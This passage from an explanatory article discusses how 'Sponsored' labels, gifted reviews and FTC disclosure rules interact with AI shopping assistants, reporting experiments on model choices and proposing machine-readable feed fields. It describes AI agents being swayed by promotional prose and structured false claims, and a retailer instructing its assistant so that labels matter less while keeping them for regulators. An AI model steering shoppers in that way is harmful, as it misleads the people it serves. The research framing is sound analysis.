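| Top row, no label | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Top row, "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| Price cut that would offset the label | 8% | 14% | 11% |

An advertisement that moves a product to the top row benefits the seller with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, even when it is labeled as paid. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label cancels most of the benefit. With all three models, the seller would do better without the label.

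A small seller has only a modest temptation to omit an honest label so far. If the $25 product keeps its position, the label costs its seller about $20 to $40 a year when assistants shape 3% of sales, and $150 to $280 when they shape 20%. A marketplace or an assistant provider that sells thousands of such placements has much more to lose, because sellers will pay less for its advertising if labels make it less effective.

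The label didn't help the shopper either. Allouah and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the models were penalizing products that were no worse than the others. In a real shop, a "Sponsored" label might carry some information because sellers who buy fake reviews also tend to advertise more, although honest sellers advertise too.

Wang found a larger effect when AI agents chose between pairs of software tools. In an exploratory test, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of five models chose a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points. With the fifth, DeepSeek-V3, the drop was three points, too small to distinguish from chance. As in Wang's tests of praise, there was little else to influence the choice. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the change was 12 points. Labelling the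 particular product therefore seems more useful than giving a model a general warning.

Wadi and Ma found that the effect of a sponsored label depends on whom the assistant is instructed to serve. A retailer could therefore protect its advertising income by instructing its assistant in a way that makes the labels matter less, while leaving every label in place to satisfy a regulator who looks at the page.

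People don't necessarily avoid products with such labels. In *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2020), Sahni and Nair randomly varied whether paid listings carried a disclosure for about 200,000 users of a restaurant-search app. The disclosure raised calls to the restaurant by 77%, presumably because people took the advertising as a sign of quality. Shoppers may well be more suspicious of a reviewer who received a gift than of a restaurant that advertises. But the result shows that a disclosure can attract people, while the models in ACES were somewhat less likely to choose a product that carried one.

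On Taobao, too, the option to reward reviewers openly attracted better sellers. If AI shoppers penalise every disclosed incentive, they could discourage honest schemes without affecting fake reviews, which carry no label.

### Labels for machines

The US rule defines a clear disclosure in terms of what people can see and hear. A visual disclosure must stand out through its size, contrast and location, and a spoken one must be slow and loud enough to follow. A website must show the disclosure without making readers click or hover. A badge could meet these requirements and still be missing from the product feed that an assistant reads. A disclosure placed only in the feed would reach the assistant but not the shopper.

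Average star ratings also leave out the disclosures made in individual reviews. FTC staff recognise this problem for human shoppers, warning that even properly disclosed reviews by company insiders could break the FTC Act if they noticeably raise a product's rating, because some consumers look only at the stars.

Shops could fix this by adding a few fields to their feeds, such as whether a placement is paid, how many reviews followed a gift, and the average rating without those reviews. The assistant could then use that average and tell the shopper when a placement is paid. The shop should fill in the fields because sellers have an incentive to leave them blank, and the shop knows which placements it sold and which reviews came through its own gift schemes.

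Some evidence suggests that models use information better in structured fields. When Wang put tools' capabilities and limits into such fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that could do the job 88% of the time, up from 49% with ordinary prose that praised the weaker tool. About two thirds of the improvement came from the fields and the rest from removing the praise. But nano chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise, so the fields mainly reduced the effect of the praise. Wang didn't test fields that disclose a payment.

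Sellers who buy fake reviews won't label them, so machine-readable labels would help an assistant allow for advertising and honest gift schemes but leave it as exposed as before to fake reviews bought through Facebook. Structured data can also make a false claim more persuasive, as it did with the claim of 10,000 customers and the model Jev. Sellers with fake reviews would surely fill in a field such as "independent reviews only" if they could.

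The penalty on honest labels is another problem, because requiring more labels would make hiding them more profitable. Providers could reduce the penalty by withholding the "Sponsored" field while the assistant compares products, then adding it to the answer. The model would judge the humidifier on its noise, price and reviews, and the shopper would still learn that someone had paid for its placement. A paid position near the top of the list would remain an advantage, so the assistant would also have to shuffle the listings before comparing them.
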